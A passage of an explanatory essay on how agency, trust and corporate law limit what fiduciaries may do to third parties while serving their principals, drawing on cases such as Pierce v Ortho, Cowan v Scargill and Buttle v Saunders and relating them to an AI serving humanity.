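# Limits on serving beneficiaries at third parties' expense in trust law, agency law and fiduciary theories of government, and what they imply for an AI serving humanity

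## Agents, trustees and the people outside the relationship

A fiduciary owes another person a legal duty of loyalty, which is a duty to act for that person and not for themselves or anyone else. Lawyers owe this duty to their clients, company directors to their companies, and trustees to the people for whom they look after property. Most fiduciary law concerns what fiduciaries owe to the person they serve. But fiduciaries also deal with people to whom they owe no such loyalty, and an act that helps the person served can seriously harm these outsiders.

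Courts limit what a fiduciary may do to outsiders, and philosophers disagree about whether morality sets further limits. The same questions arise on a larger scale for governments, which some theorists describe as trustees for their people, and for AI systems that might one day act on behalf of humanity. The law discussed here is mainly English and American.

### Agents

In law the word "agent" has a narrow meaning. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), an influential summary of American case law, defines agency as a fiduciary relationship between two people, in which the *agent* acts for the *principal* and under the principal's control, and both agree to this. Kleinberger (2011), in *Introductory Concepts in the Law of Agency*, gives the example of a landowner who wants to sell a piece of land quickly because she is about to travel around the world. She gives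 a real estate broker a power of attorney, a document that lets the broker sign the contract and close the sale. The landowner is the principal and the broker is her agent. The buyer is a *third party*, someone who is affected by the agent's acts but for whom the agent does not act. People usually appoint agents in order to deal with third parties.

Agency requires consent, which courts judge by outward signs, but it doesn't require a contract or payment. Kleinberger illustrates this with the death of Thomas Becket, Archbishop of Canterbury. Henry II of England asked aloud whether nobody would rid him of Becket, and four barons who overheard him killed the archbishop. On Kleinberger's analysis, the barons were Henry's agents, even if he didn't intend them to be, and Becket was the third party.

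An agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the relationship. Under the more specific duties in the American Law Institute's text, an agent may not take a private benefit from a third party in the course of the work, compete with the principal, or use the principal's property or confidential information for other purposes. The principal can consent to such conduct, but only for a particular act or a foreseeable type of act, and only after the agent has disclosed the material facts. DeMott and Tan (2025), in *An Overview of Agency Doctrine*, treat this loyalty as part of what agency is, but note that in UK law it is a strong default that the parties can agree to depart from.

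An AI agent, like other software "agents", is an agent in the legal sense only by analogy. Kleinberger wrote in 2011 that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent, even when it serves as a go-between. DeMott and Tan warn that what people in business or academia call an agent may not meet the legal definition.

### Trustees

A trust has three roles where agency has two. The *settlor* creates the trust and puts property into it. The *trustee* holds that property and must use it for the *beneficiary*. Suppose a woman leaves her savings by will to her brother, to spend on her grandson's education until the grandson turns 25. She is the settlor, her brother is the trustee and her grandson is the beneficiary. The brother becomes the legal owner of the money but may not treat it as his own. In *Hopcraft v Close Brothers*, a 2025 car-finance case, the UK Supreme Court called a trustee of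 this kind the paradigm of a fiduciary. The court added that judges have often decided who else is a fiduciary by comparing them with trustees.

The *Uniform Trust Code* (National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, 2000), a model statute for American states, requires a trustee to run the trust "solely in the interests of the beneficiaries". Beneficiaries may include people not yet born, but a person does not become one merely by profiting incidentally from the trust or earning a fee for working for the trustee. A settlor can also create a trust for the care of an animal, but the animal is not a beneficiary in the usual sense, and a person appointed by the settlor or a court has to enforce the trust on its behalf.

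The main difference between an agent and a trustee is control. *Trusts Agency and the Ability to Delegate*, by the trust company Greenleaf Trust, makes this point to correct the common belief that a trustee is the beneficiaries' agent. Kleinberger's landowner can phone her broker from abroad and call off the sale, and the broker must comply because agents must follow all of a principal's lawful instructions. She can also end the broker's authority, in most cases even if she promised not to. If she dies on the trip, that authority ends as soon as the broker learns of her death.

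The grandson has no such power over his great-uncle and cannot order him to buy a motorcycle. Nobody can ask the grandmother what she would have wanted, so the great-uncle relies on the words of the will and his own judgement about what counts as education and how much of it to pay for. A trustee must also take title to the trust's property, while an agent normally does not own the principal's property, as Greenleaf Trust notes.

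Some arrangements blur this contrast. A settlor who has kept the power to revoke a trust can direct the trustee much as a principal directs an agent, and a principal can sign a document that lets an agent's authority continue after the principal loses mental capacity. But the difference still matters to third parties in ordinary cases, because an agent who treats them harshly usually has a living principal who asked for it or could have stopped it, whereas a trustee may be following a document with no such person involved.

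A fiduciary can owe loyalty to more than one person, even though English judges often describe that loyalty as "single-minded". The UK Supreme Court gives the example of a trustee who must choose which of several beneficiaries will receive money. Some will lose by the choice, but the trustee is loyal to all of them as long as the choice is impartial and the trustee has no stake in it. This duty of impartiality covers only the beneficiaries, so a *non-beneficiary* (a third party to a trust) has no claim to equal consideration when the trustee decides who gets what.

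### Where the rules come from

Neither the *Restatement of Agency* nor the *Uniform Trust Code* is law by itself. The American Law Institute is a private organisation, founded in 1923, and its Restatements summarise what judges have decided. Each rule appears in bold type, which lawyers call black letter. According to the Institute's *What is inside a Restatement?* (2025), its members and Council approve the rule and the comments and illustrations that explain it, while the Reporters' Notes are the drafters' own work. Because Restatements are intended for courts, the drafters write like a judge announcing the law in a case and avoid the commands of a statute (American Law Institute, 2025).

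Courts do not have to follow a Restatement merely because the Institute published it, but a great many choose to. Balganesh's *Relying on Restatements* (2022) found that courts in every American jurisdiction use them, and counted more than 9,880 decisions since 1922 that mention one. Many judges parse the wording as if it were a statute, which Balganesh criticises. But Justice Antonin Scalia of the US Supreme Court warned in 2015 that modern Restatements were of questionable value, and in 2019 the Texas legislature declared that they "are not controlling" in the state, as *What is Persuasive Authority and When Does it Stop Being Persuasive* (2020) recounts.

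Part of the unease arises because the drafters do more than summarise. The ALI Adviser, a site on the Institute's work, describes a situation in which thirty jurisdictions have adopted one rule but the twenty that considered the issue most recently went the other way. The drafters may give weight to that trend and even reject the majority rule, provided they say so and explain why. A Restatement is therefore good evidence of American law where the courts agree, but weaker evidence where they do not.

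The *Uniform Trust Code* binds trustees only where a state has enacted it, often with local changes. Colorado's *C.R.S. Section 15-5-103*, for instance, repeats the Code's definition of a settlor almost word for word. Most of the Code's rules are defaults that a settlor can override in the terms of the trust, but no settlor can release a trustee from the duty to act in good faith and for the beneficiaries' benefit. In the United Kingdom, a long-running treatise has the place in agency law that the Restatement has in America, and judges have largely made the law of fiduciary duties.

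### Harm and wrong

A *harm* is a setback to someone's interests, while a *wrong* is a breach of a duty owed to them. The two often coincide, but either can occur without the other.

Suppose a couple ask a broker to buy a house that another family also wants, and the broker bids more than the family can afford. The broker has harmed the family, which loses the house and perhaps the money it spent on a survey. But nobody has wronged the family, because neither the couple nor their broker had a duty to leave the house for someone else.

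Suppose instead that the broker tells the family that the owner has taken the house off the market. The family believes this and stops bidding, and the couple get the house at a lower price. The family has lost the same house as before, but this time the broker has also wronged it by lying to make it give up.

A *tort* is a civil wrong, such as fraud or trespass, for which the injured person can sue. Fraud and interference with other people's economic interests are among the main subjects of the volume on economic harm in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*. Some torts require no loss. Johnson's *Existence of an Injury* gives the example of trespass to land, where a landowner can sue someone for walking across the land even if the walk caused no loss. A negligence claim, by contrast, requires that the carelessness injured someone.

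Forbidding fiduciaries to harm outsiders would be far more demanding than forbidding them to wrong outsiders. Under the stricter rule, the broker could not outbid anyone, and much ordinary business on behalf of clients would have to stop. If only wronging outsiders were forbidden, the outbid family would have no complaint, however much it had lost.

### The question

A loyal fiduciary has to prefer some people to others. What stops her from making everyone else pay for it?

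The duty of loyalty does not supply an obvious answer. The English judge Lord Justice Millett gave the description of a fiduciary that the UK Supreme Court treats as classic. He mentions third persons only as people whom the fiduciary may not benefit without the principal's informed consent, and he lists no duty to avoid harming them.

Judges and regulators often tell trustees to act in the best interests of the beneficiaries. In *The Short-form 'Best Interests Duty'* (2018), the English barrister David Pollard asks whether a trustee must then rob a bank and give the money to the trust. He offers the example as a reason not to take the phrase literally, and few people would disagree. It is harder to say what rules out the robbery. Perhaps the duty of loyalty never required it, or perhaps it did but the trustee's separate duty to the bank overrides it.

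The *Hopcraft* case shows that the law can protect people who are owed no duty of loyalty. The UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary of Hopcraft and another v Close Brothers Limited* (2025) describes claimants who bought cars on credit arranged by the dealers, who took commissions from the lenders with little or no disclosure. The court rejected the buyers' argument that the dealers owed them loyalty, because each party was plainly pursuing its own interests. One buyer still won under a statute on unfair credit relationships. The commission in his case was 55% of the total charge for credit, and his paperwork had hidden the dealer's commercial tie to the lender. The court awarded him the commission with interest.

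In broad terms, it is well settled in law that a duty of loyalty to one person does not permit legal wrongs against another. The moral limits are contested. Some people hold that a fiduciary should also refuse acts that are lawful but dishonourable, though there is some English authority against any such limit.

Governments face the question because they act for one population while their decisions on trade, borders and war also affect others. If a government resembles a trustee, it matters whether foreigners are among its beneficiaries and, if they are not, what it may do to them.

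An AI set to serve humanity would have a very large class of beneficiaries, but animals would be outside it unless the designers chose to include them. Other AI systems would be too, if any have interests of their own. Loyalty to humanity would not, by itself, protect either group.

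## Why a principal cannot authorize an agent to commit a wrong

Suppose that Kleinberger's landowner tells her broker to assure buyers that the well on the land never runs dry, though both of them know it is empty every August. A buyer who believes the assurance and pays extra for the land has been defrauded. But because the landowner has asked for the lie and would profit from it, the broker's duty to serve her might seem to require him to tell it.

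American agency law does not require an agent to lie to a buyer for a landowner. If the agent lies anyway, he and the landowner are both liable to the buyer.

### Which orders an agent has to obey

The American Law Institute's rule that agents must obey their principals covers only "lawful instructions", so a broker can refuse a landowner's instruction to defraud a buyer without breaching any duty to the landowner.

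In *Law-Following AI*, which argues for AI agents that refuse illegal orders, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues quote a fuller version of the rule from an American legal encyclopedia. An agent need not comply with instructions that may expose the agent to criminal, civil or administrative sanctions, or that exceed the principal's own legal right to direct the agent. Because civil sanctions count, the broker doesn't have to show that the landowner wanted a crime. It is enough that the buyer could sue the broker.

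The landowner cannot avoid the rule by getting the broker to promise in advance to lie about the well. If the broker signs a contract to do so and then tells the buyer the truth, no court will enforce the promise against him.

This helps with the puzzle of whether the trustee's loyalty never required the bank robbery or whether some other duty overrode that loyalty. *Law-Following AI* leans towards an override, since O'Keefe and colleagues describe obedience as "qualified by a higher-order duty to follow the law". *Understanding the Complex Loyalty of Lawyers* raises a similar question about whether lawyers' loyalty to clients is constrained from outside to protect the public or has limits of its own that reflect other people's interests.

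The broker should not lie on either account, but the two differ on whether the landowner has a grievance afterwards. On the first, the broker had a duty to lie that something weightier overrode, so she could complain that he had let her down and perhaps ask for compensation for the lost sale. On the second, his duty never extended to lying, so she has nothing to complain about. The Restatement's wording fits the second account better, and so does the rule that makes his promise unenforceable.

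### Who is liable to the injured person

If the broker does tell the lie, the buyer can sue him personally, and the landowner's order is no defence. *The Liability of Managers and Other Agents for Their Own Actions* (Business Law Today, 2015) explains that an agent whose tort harms a third party is liable even if the agent was acting for someone else, and even if that person is liable too.

The landowner is liable as well. According to H2O's *Tort Liability*, a chapter of an online casebook, a principal is liable for a tort that the agent had actual authority to commit, meaning that the agent reasonably believed, from what the principal said or did, that the principal wanted the act. The principal is also liable if she approves of the tort afterwards. In the casebook's example, someone who sends a driver he knows is terrible to deliver a pizza in an ice storm is liable, along with the driver,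 for any car the driver hits.

A seller may be liable even for a lie that her broker made up himself. If she gave buyers reason to think that he spoke for her, and he used that position to deceive one of them, that buyer can sue her. Employers are liable more broadly, for torts that their employees commit within the scope of the job, whether or not anyone ordered them. The victim can generally sue the agent, the principal, or both, but can recover the same loss only once.

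The word "authorize" is ambiguous here. In one sense the landowner did authorize the lie, which makes her liable for it, but she could not make it lawful. Her permission settles matters between her and the broker, but the buyer was never a party to it. Many people would say that in morality, too, nobody can pass on a right she does not have. However, some legal *privileges*, which are permissions to do what would otherwise be a tort, do pass from a principal to an agent.

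Lawyers once explained agency through the fiction that an agent has no identity apart from the principal. Dalley notes in *A Theory of Agency Law* that no one supports this fiction today, and the broker's case suggests why. If the broker had no separate identity, it would be strange for the buyer to sue him at all. In *The Contours and Composition of Agency Doctrine*, DeMott, who was chief drafter of the current Restatement of Agency, describes an agent as an extension of the principal who nonetheless keeps a separate legal personality. On that view, the broker can commit the landowner to a sale and still be answerable for his own conduct.

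The rule for contracts is different. If the broker signs an honest contract of sale on the landowner's behalf and she later refuses to hand over the land, the buyer can sue her but normally not the broker. Saylor Academy's *Agent's Personal Liability* gives the example of an agent who orders $25 million of rolled aluminium for an aircraft manufacturer. The agent could not possibly pay for it, and nobody involved expected the agent to. For torts, the same text says it would be bad social policy to let people escape liability because they were acting for someone else.

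The difference comes from who owed what to the buyer. The landowner promised to transfer the land, and the broker only delivered that promise. But the broker had his own duty not to defraud people. He had it before he met the landowner, and she had no power to cancel it.

### Lawful orders that the agent thinks unethical

Suppose instead that the well is fine. An elderly tenant has farmed the land for forty years and hopes to buy it, but the landowner orders the broker to sell to the highest bidder. The order is lawful, but the broker thinks it is shabby. Does he have to follow it?

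The words "lawful instructions" imply that an agent must obey any lawful order for as long as he remains the principal's agent. Other descriptions of the duty are less strict. Saylor Academy's *Duties between Agent and Principal* describes a duty to obey "reasonable directions" about how to do the work, so an order to keep going until the job is done does not oblige anyone to go without food or sleep. Oregon Realtors, a trade association, goes further and advises that the duty does not extend to acts that are "illegal, unethical or in conflict with other legal duties". However, its advice is weak evidence of the law and does not specify whose ethics count.

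In *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp* (1980), the Supreme Court of New Jersey dealt with that problem in an employment dispute. Grace Pierce was a director of medical research at the drug company Ortho. In 1975 she was the only physician on a team developing loperamide, a liquid medicine for diarrhoea in infants, children and elderly people. The formula contained saccharin, whose safety scientists disputed. The team at first agreed that the formula was unsuitable for the United States. A version with less saccharin might have been ready in about three months.

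Pierce's colleagues then decided to go ahead with the original formula, apparently because the marketing division wanted it. She objected that continuing would violate the Hippocratic oath as she understood it. Her supervisor took her off the project, and she resigned because she believed the company was demoting her. The court assumed in her favour that Ortho had ended her employment over the saccharin dispute.

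Pierce was an employee *at will*, which traditionally meant that Ortho could dismiss her for any reason or none. The judges created an exception that bars an employer from dismissing someone for refusing an act that would violate a "clear mandate of public policy". Such a mandate can come from legislation, regulations or earlier judicial decisions and, in certain instances, from a profession's code of ethics. An employee's personal morals are not enough. The majority thought that chaos would follow if each doctor in a laboratory could decide by individual conscience whether a project should continue.

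Pierce lost under the new rule. She had argued that saccharin was controversial but had not tried to prove it was dangerous. The majority also thought she could not have hurt a patient by continuing her work, because Ortho needed clearance from the Food and Drug Administration before it could test the drug on anyone.

Justice Pashman agreed with the rule but dissented from the result. He cited professional standards such as the Declaration of Helsinki and the Nuremberg Code, several of which instruct doctors to judge for themselves whether an experiment is too risky. The majority replied that Pierce had not invoked those codes and that the work she refused did not involve human subjects. That answers him on the facts, but the majority's distinction between professional ethics and personal morals is hard to apply when a profession's code instructs a doctor to follow her own judgement about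 risk.

*Pierce* decided when an employer has to pay for dismissing someone, not whether an employee breaches a duty by refusing an order. It therefore does not establish that agents have no duty to obey lawful but unethical orders. The majority added that nothing in the opinion restricted an employee's right to refuse work she believed to be unethical. Pierce could therefore refuse the work, although Ortho could stop employing her if she did.

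The Supreme Court of Vermont used a similar test in *LoPresti v. Rutland Regional Health Services, Inc* (2004). A doctor alleged that his employer had fired him for refusing to refer patients to colleagues whose care he considered improper. He relied on his professional code and state law, and the court asked whether there was a "clear and compelling public policy" against the reason for the dismissal. *Preventing the Professional's Impossible Choice*, an article on South Carolina law, finds that most American states now allow some claim of this kind.

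An agent with no duty to obey an order may still be fired for refusing it, though the law protects agents more dependably when the order was illegal. The Supreme Court of New Jersey surveyed earlier cases in which courts had allowed claims by an X-ray technician who refused to perform catheterizations she was not legally permitted to perform, and by a man who refused to give false answers to a legislative committee. But in 1977 the courts of Alabama rejected the claim of an employee who said she had lost her job for refusing to falsify medical records.

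### Refusing, resigning and telling others

An agent often can't be sure whether an order is lawful. The rules for lawyers deal with this more fully than general agency law does, because lawyers regularly take instructions from clients, some of which are improper.

An article from the D.C. Bar, the lawyers' association of Washington, D.C., discusses a lawyer's duty to follow the client's directions alongside Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which ordinary people proved alarmingly willing to obey. D.C.'s rules contain express exceptions to the duty, and a lawyer may not help a client commit a crime or a fraud. The rules reproduced in H2O's *Practical Application of Rules and Research* also let a lawyer refuse to take part in conduct she believes is unlawful, even if there is some support for the argument that it is legal.

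Washington Courts' *RPC 5.2 Responsibilities of a Subordinate Lawyer* (1985) requires lawyers in Washington State to follow the professional rules even when someone else directs them to break them. But a junior lawyer does not violate the rules by following her supervisor's reasonable answer to an arguable question. The supervisor's order can also be relevant to whether she knew enough to be at fault.

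An agent can resign. Under the American Law Institute's rules, an agent's authority ends when the agent renounces it and the principal has notice of this, whatever they agreed beforehand. The landowner therefore can't keep the broker as her agent against his will, even if their contract says he will stay until the land is sold. If he leaves early without good reason, he may owe her damages for breach of contract.

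Telling outsiders is harder to justify because an agent owes the principal a duty of confidentiality. A broker who warns the buyer about the well might seem to breach that duty to the landowner. But American law makes exceptions for serious wrongdoing. An agent may generally report that the principal is committing or is about to commit a crime, and the American Bar Association's model rules let a lawyer reveal a client's confidences to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm.

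When the principal is an organization, it may be unclear whose secret the agent is keeping. In *Duties to Organizational Clients*, Simon (2016) lists "reporting out", or disclosure outside the organization for its own benefit, among the cases that remain difficult. Managers may want a lawyer to keep quiet about something that is damaging the company, but her client is the company, and the law that defines the company does not always settle who may speak for it.

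Employees who were permitted to speak up have not always been protected from dismissal either. The Supreme Court of New Jersey has discussed three cases on this question from the 1970s. A General Motors employee lost his case after he tried to correct false impressions that the company had given its business associates. An Indiana court found no declared public policy against dismissing a worker for reporting that a supervisor took kickbacks. But a West Virginia bank employee who pressed his employer to comply with consumer credit laws won. Legislatures have since passed many statutes to protect whistleblowers.

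Most of these rules concern what an agent may decline to do. The broker must not lie to the buyer, because he would be committing a tort himself. But agency law doesn't also require him to protect the buyer. For example, he doesn't have to find out whether the landowner has hired a less scrupulous broker, or sabotage the sale if she has. Other laws may impose further duties on him, such as a statutory duty to disclose known defects in a property.

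A similar exception applies even in the armed forces, where disobedience is normally an offence. O'Keefe and colleagues note that American soldiers have a duty to disobey some unlawful orders, including orders from the president. Civil servants have a right to refuse unlawful orders, though its extent is unclear. A duty to disobey an unlawful order is much narrower than a duty to stop the commander from finding someone else to carry it out.

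### Company directors

Directors mostly run their company without waiting for instructions, so a rule about which orders to obey does little to restrain them. Courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, impose a similar limit through the director's duty of good faith.

Suppose the directors of a chemical company learn that dumping waste illegally would save $5 million a year, and they expect the fines to come to $1 million. If their only duty were to make money for the company, they would have to consider dumping the waste.

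In the *Walt Disney* case of 2006, the Supreme Court of Delaware gave examples of bad faith by a corporate fiduciary. One of them, which O'Keefe and colleagues quote, is acting "with the intent to violate applicable positive law", meaning the law in force. The test depends on the directors' intention and makes no exception for profitable violations. *Disney* concerned a huge severance payment to a departing executive, so the court was describing bad faith in general rather than ruling on a board that had broken the law. Still, its statement clearly covers the directors in the example.

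Dalley notes from another Delaware decision that good faith in this sense is part of the duty of loyalty. The directors' case therefore goes further than the broker's. The broker breaches no duty to the landowner when he refuses to lie to the buyer, but the directors are disloyal to the company they were trying to enrich when they choose to dump the waste. A director who makes an honest mistake about a doubtful regulation is not disloyal in this way, since she did not intend to break the law.

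In the 1996 *Caremark* case, a Delaware court held that directors also have a duty to monitor their company for violations of law by the people who work for it. This duty goes beyond the permission most agents have to refuse to commit a wrong, and it is easier to justify for directors because they are in charge of the company.

Delaware lets people form a corporation only for "lawful business or purposes", and courts can dissolve one that repeatedly breaks the law, although they regard this as an extreme remedy. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a state has an obvious interest in not creating artificial persons that disregard its laws, especially since it can't easily monitor them. If they are right, a company's directors can't claim that profitable lawbreaking serves its purposes, because the state never allowed the company an unlawful purpose.

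### Dalley's theory: a prohibition or a price?

Dalley offers a general explanation of agency law, the *cost-benefit internalization theory*. A principal who chooses to do business through an agent must bear the foreseeable consequences of that choice, and in return she may keep the benefits. The argument rests partly on the economic claim that people make better decisions when they bear the costs of what they do, and partly on the moral claim that a person cannot justly keep the gains from an activity while refusing to pay for the damage.

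Dalley compares an agent to a technology that lets a principal do more than she could alone. Without agency law, the consequences of the agent's acts would fall on the agent or on whoever got hurt. Agency law assigns them to the principal, leaving her in the same legal position as if she had acted in person.

This explains the principal's liability very well. A builder who sends a driver across a neighbour's field must pay for the ruined crops, as if she had driven across it herself. It also explains much of what the driver owes her. Because she bears the risks of the business, the driver must work carefully and give her any profit from the job.

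But suppose the short cut across the field saves the builder $50,000 and does $10,000 of damage. If she pays the neighbour in full, she has borne the cost of her choice and is still $40,000 better off. Why shouldn't she order the driver to do it again tomorrow? A theory about who bears the costs seems to allow trespassing as long as the builder pays for the damage, while the rules described above look more like a prohibition.

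One reply from within the theory is that agency law, as Dalley describes it, keeps the use of an agent from changing the legal consequences of what the principal does. If the builder had no right to drive across the field herself, she gains none by hiring a driver. This is a good answer as far as the builder is concerned, although the prohibition comes from the law of trespass and agency law only preserves it.

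The reply does less to explain the driver's position. Dalley counts obedience among the benefits that a principal has bargained for and should receive, so on the cost argument alone, a builder who is willing to pay for all the damage has a fair claim to the driver's obedience. Yet the driver may refuse, and a court won't enforce his promise to comply. If he agrees to do the work, the builder may not have to cover his losses either. Principals normally reimburse their agents for losses in authorized transactions, but Dalley notes that the previous Restatement made an exception for agents who were at fault. That exception would be odd if the only aim were to send costs back to the principal, because it leaves some of them with the driver.

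These rules can't be explained unless the driver also has duties of his own to the neighbour. O'Keefe and colleagues find that all of agency law developed on the assumption that agents have an independent obligation to obey the law and remain accountable when they break it. If the driver refuses and nobody takes his place, the neighbour's crops are not damaged, whereas the builder's liability only compensates the neighbour afterwards, and only if the neighbour can find out who crossed the field, prove it and afford a lawsuit.

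## How far a trustee must go for the beneficiaries: illegal and dishonourable acts

Unlike the builder's driver, a trustee usually isn't given orders. But she might think her duty to the beneficiaries obliges her to take a short cut across the neighbour's field if it would save the trust $50,000.

Trustees may not commit legal wrongs for their beneficiaries. The law is less clear about conduct that is lawful but dishonourable, such as breaking a handshake deal because someone else has offered more. An English judge held in 1950 that trustees may have to break such a deal. Yet English courts hold their own officers, who also look after other people's money, to a higher standard.

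### Unlawful trusts and unlawful terms

Suppose the grandmother who left her savings for her grandson's education also told her brother, the trustee, to bribe a university admissions officer if the boy's marks were poor. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Trusts (Third)*, a trust term is invalid if its purpose is unlawful or if carrying it out requires a crime or a tort. The instruction to bribe is therefore invalid, but the rest of the trust can normally stand. If she had left the money only for bribes, the whole trust would fail and the money would usually go back to her estate.

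The Uniform Trust Code similarly allows people to create a trust only to the extent that its purposes are lawful, possible to achieve and not contrary to public policy, and a settlor cannot override this rule. According to the drafters' comment, trusts that tend to encourage crimes or torts are contrary to public policy.

An agent may refuse an unlawful order, but under the Restatement a trustee has a duty not to comply with a term that the trustee knows or should know is unlawful. The brother therefore cannot defend the bribe by pointing to the will or by saying that he deliberately avoided finding out whether bribery was a crime.

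### Who pays when a trustee injures an outsider

Unlike a company, a traditional trust is not a legal person, so someone injured by work done for the trust had to sue the trustee. In *Benett v Wyndham*, an English case of 1862, the trustee of a country estate told his bailiff to have some trees felled. The woodcutters let a bough fall on a passer-by and broke his leg. The passer-by recovered damages from the trustee, who legally owned the estate but had not been careless himself.

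The trustee then asked to take the money from the estate, and the court allowed it because he had meant well, acted with due diligence and employed a suitable person to do a job that was part of his duties. Lawyers call this right to reimbursement an *indemnity*.

The indemnity covers only liabilities that a trustee incurs properly. If the trustee had knowingly sent the woodcutters to take timber from a neighbour's land, he could not have expected the estate to cover what he owed the neighbour, however much it had earned from the timber.

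The Uniform Trust Code reaches a similar result through different rules. A trustee is personally liable for a tort committed in running the trust only if she was personally at fault, but the injured person can still sue her in her capacity as trustee and recover from the trust's property. If the trust has little property and the trustee is rich and blameless, the injured person might go unpaid under the Code, whereas the passer-by in *Benett* could have collected from the trustee herself.

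Both approaches fit Dalley's view that people should bear the costs of activities carried out for their benefit, because the beneficiaries' property pays for ordinary accidents. But a trustee who deliberately does wrong to enrich her beneficiaries, for example by trespassing, takes the legal risk herself, while any gain goes to them.

### Breaking a handshake deal

The trustees in *Buttle v Saunders* had informally agreed to sell some land for £6,142 but had not yet made a binding contract when someone else offered £6,500. They wanted to go ahead with the first buyer because they felt bound in honour. Mr Justice Wynn-Parry held that they had a duty to consider and explore the better offer, and that their sense of honour was not reason enough to complete the first sale.

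He accepted that an ordinary owner who keeps his word in such circumstances deserves credit. But trustees have less freedom, because they have an overriding duty to get the best price they can for the beneficiaries, who would have lost £358 if the trustees had kept their word.

The first buyer stood to lose the land, which would have harmed her but not legally wronged her, since the trustees had no legal duty to sell to her. Many people would still say that the trustees had given her their word and would wrong her morally by breaking it. The judge did not deny this, but he gave it no weight against the duty to the beneficiaries.

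Wynn-Parry added that trustees need not accept every higher offer, however late it arrives, and could sometimes properly stay with a lower one. He cited the proverb about a bird in the hand. A late bidder may be slow to sign or short of money, while the first buyer is ready to pay. Trustees may therefore turn down £6,500 out of prudence on the beneficiaries' behalf if they doubt that it will arrive, but shame at taking the money is not a valid reason to refuse it.

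Other authorities have followed both the rule and its qualification, including an Alberta court in a 1995 judgment excerpted in Alexi's *What is the duty of the trustees of an estate to accept*. In Britain, the retired judge Lord Denning suggested in a parliamentary question that the decision did not apply to charities (Hansard, 1989). The minister replied that the Charity Commissioners, who then supervised charities, thought the duty to sell land on the best terms available applied equally to charities.

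### The mineworkers' pension fund

*Cowan v Scargill* (1984) is the best-known English statement that a trustee's honour comes second to the beneficiaries' interests. The mineworkers' pension scheme held about £3 billion. The National Coal Board had appointed five of the scheme's ten trustees, and the National Union of Mineworkers had appointed the other five, including its leader, Arthur Scargill. The union hoped to help the mines by having the scheme make no new overseas investments, gradually sell its existing ones, and withdraw from industries that competed with coal.

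The Coal Board's trustees went to court, where Scargill represented himself and his four colleagues. The judge, Sir Robert Megarry, held that the five would be in breach of trust if they followed the union's policy. Many beneficiaries were pensioners or widows, who had little to gain from a stronger coal industry and could lose a good deal if the fund weakened.

Megarry said that trustees must put their beneficiaries' interests first, within the limits of the law. In a trust set up to provide money, those interests are normally financial. Trustees who object to tobacco or armaments can avoid them in their own investments, but must not refuse them for the trust if they would be the better investment. He added that trustees "may even have to act dishonourably (though not illegally)" if the beneficiaries' interests require it.

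His example was the 1950 land sale, where the dishonourable act was a fairly mild one, backing out of an informal deal. Megarry's words also seem to require a trustee to evict an elderly tenant after forty years for a slightly higher rent, but it is uncertain whether he would have gone that far. Nobody in the pension case had asked the trustees to do anything dishonourable, so his remark was unnecessary to the decision, and later judges are free to depart from it.

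Pollard gives further reasons to treat the judgment with caution. It came from a trial court, whose decisions do not bind other trial judges. One side had no lawyer. Both sides accepted that trustees must act in the beneficiaries' best interests, so Megarry never heard an argument against that principle. In Pollard's account, they disagreed about whether the miners' interests included their jobs or only what the pension scheme owed them.

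*Revisiting Cowan v Scargill* reports that some critics argue the decision has no basis in earlier law, and that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, has suggested it could be disregarded. The article overstates Megarry's position when it says he made financial return the trustees' only concern. He accepted that trustees who chose an equally good investment on ethical grounds would be hard to criticise in practice. He imagined a trust whose beneficiaries were all adults with strict moral views, who might prefer a smaller income to one from sources they thought evil. He expected such cases to be very rare.

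Even these exceptions give no weight to the outsider's interests. Suppose a pension fund could profit from a factory that treats its workers badly. On Megarry's approach, the trustees may decline to invest if the fund loses nothing by it, or if the beneficiaries themselves would rather not have the money, but the workers' suffering is not by itself a reason to accept a lower return.

### Best interests or proper purposes

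If the best-interests duty covers only lawful acts, as Megarry said, it cannot require the bank robbery. But Pollard points out that this limit is not enough, because the duty, taken literally, would still seem to require a trustee to give the trust all of her own money. That would be lawful and would benefit the beneficiaries, but nobody thinks trustees have to do it.

Pollard therefore prefers a test of *proper purpose*. A trust gives its trustee certain powers, such as powers to sell, invest and pay money out, and she must use each for the purpose for which it was given. Robbing a bank or giving away her own savings is not an exercise of any of these powers, so the duty does not apply to either, and the law does not have to override it as it does on Megarry's wording.

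Several lawyers have moved towards this view. In a 2015 case about a merchant navy pension fund, Mrs Justice Asplin held that the purpose of a trust defines the beneficiaries' best interests. The Law Commission called the best-interests duty a "bundle of duties", or shorthand for other, more specific rules. But Professor Geraint Thomas, whose article Pollard discusses, thinks that courts cannot simply drop the idea, and that it is no vaguer than "prudence" or "reasonableness".

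The choice can make a practical difference. In a 2017 dispute over British Airways pensions, the trustees had a power to change the scheme's rules. Their barrister had advised them that this power did not exist to give members the best possible benefits, so they should not use it merely to make members better off. Pollard thinks pension trustees should try to pay the benefits that the scheme is meant to provide, which may be less than the most they could get from the employer.

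This gives an employer some protection, but it would not obviously help the first buyer of the land. The purpose of a power to sell land is usually to raise money for the beneficiaries, so a trustee who accepts a lower price to keep a clear conscience is arguably using the power for a purpose of her own. Megarry said that trustees must not use their powers for ulterior purposes, even if they don't profit from doing so. The proper-purpose test can therefore be just as hard on outsiders when a trust's only purpose is to provide money.

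### Charities

Charities have other purposes, so English judges have given their trustees more discretion. In *Harries v Church Commissioners*, heard in 1991, the Bishop of Oxford and two other clergymen challenged the Church Commissioners, who held investments to support Church of England clergy. The Commissioners already avoided armaments, gambling, tobacco and newspapers, but the clergymen wanted stricter limits on investment in companies connected with South Africa. Sir Donald Nicholls refused to make the declarations they asked for, which he thought ambiguous and unnecessary.

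His account of the general law has mattered more than the result. Trustees of a charity should start by seeking the best return consistent with prudence, since most charities need money. They may depart from this when an investment conflicts with the charity's own aims, as tobacco shares would for a cancer research charity, or when it would drive away donors or make people reluctant to accept the charity's help. They may also accommodate people who object to an investment on moral grounds, as long as this does not risk significant financial detriment. But trustees must not use the charity's investments to make moral statements at its expense.

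The cancer charity was an easy example, because avoiding tobacco leaves plenty of other shares to buy. Thirty years later, the trustees of two environmental charities, which held about £42 million and £22 million, wanted to invest in line with the Paris climate agreement. Their policy would exclude more than half of all publicly traded companies. In *Butler-Sloss and ors v Charity Commission for England and Wales and anor* (Green, 2022), the judge had to decide whether the law forbade investments that conflicted with a charity's aims or left the choice to the trustees.

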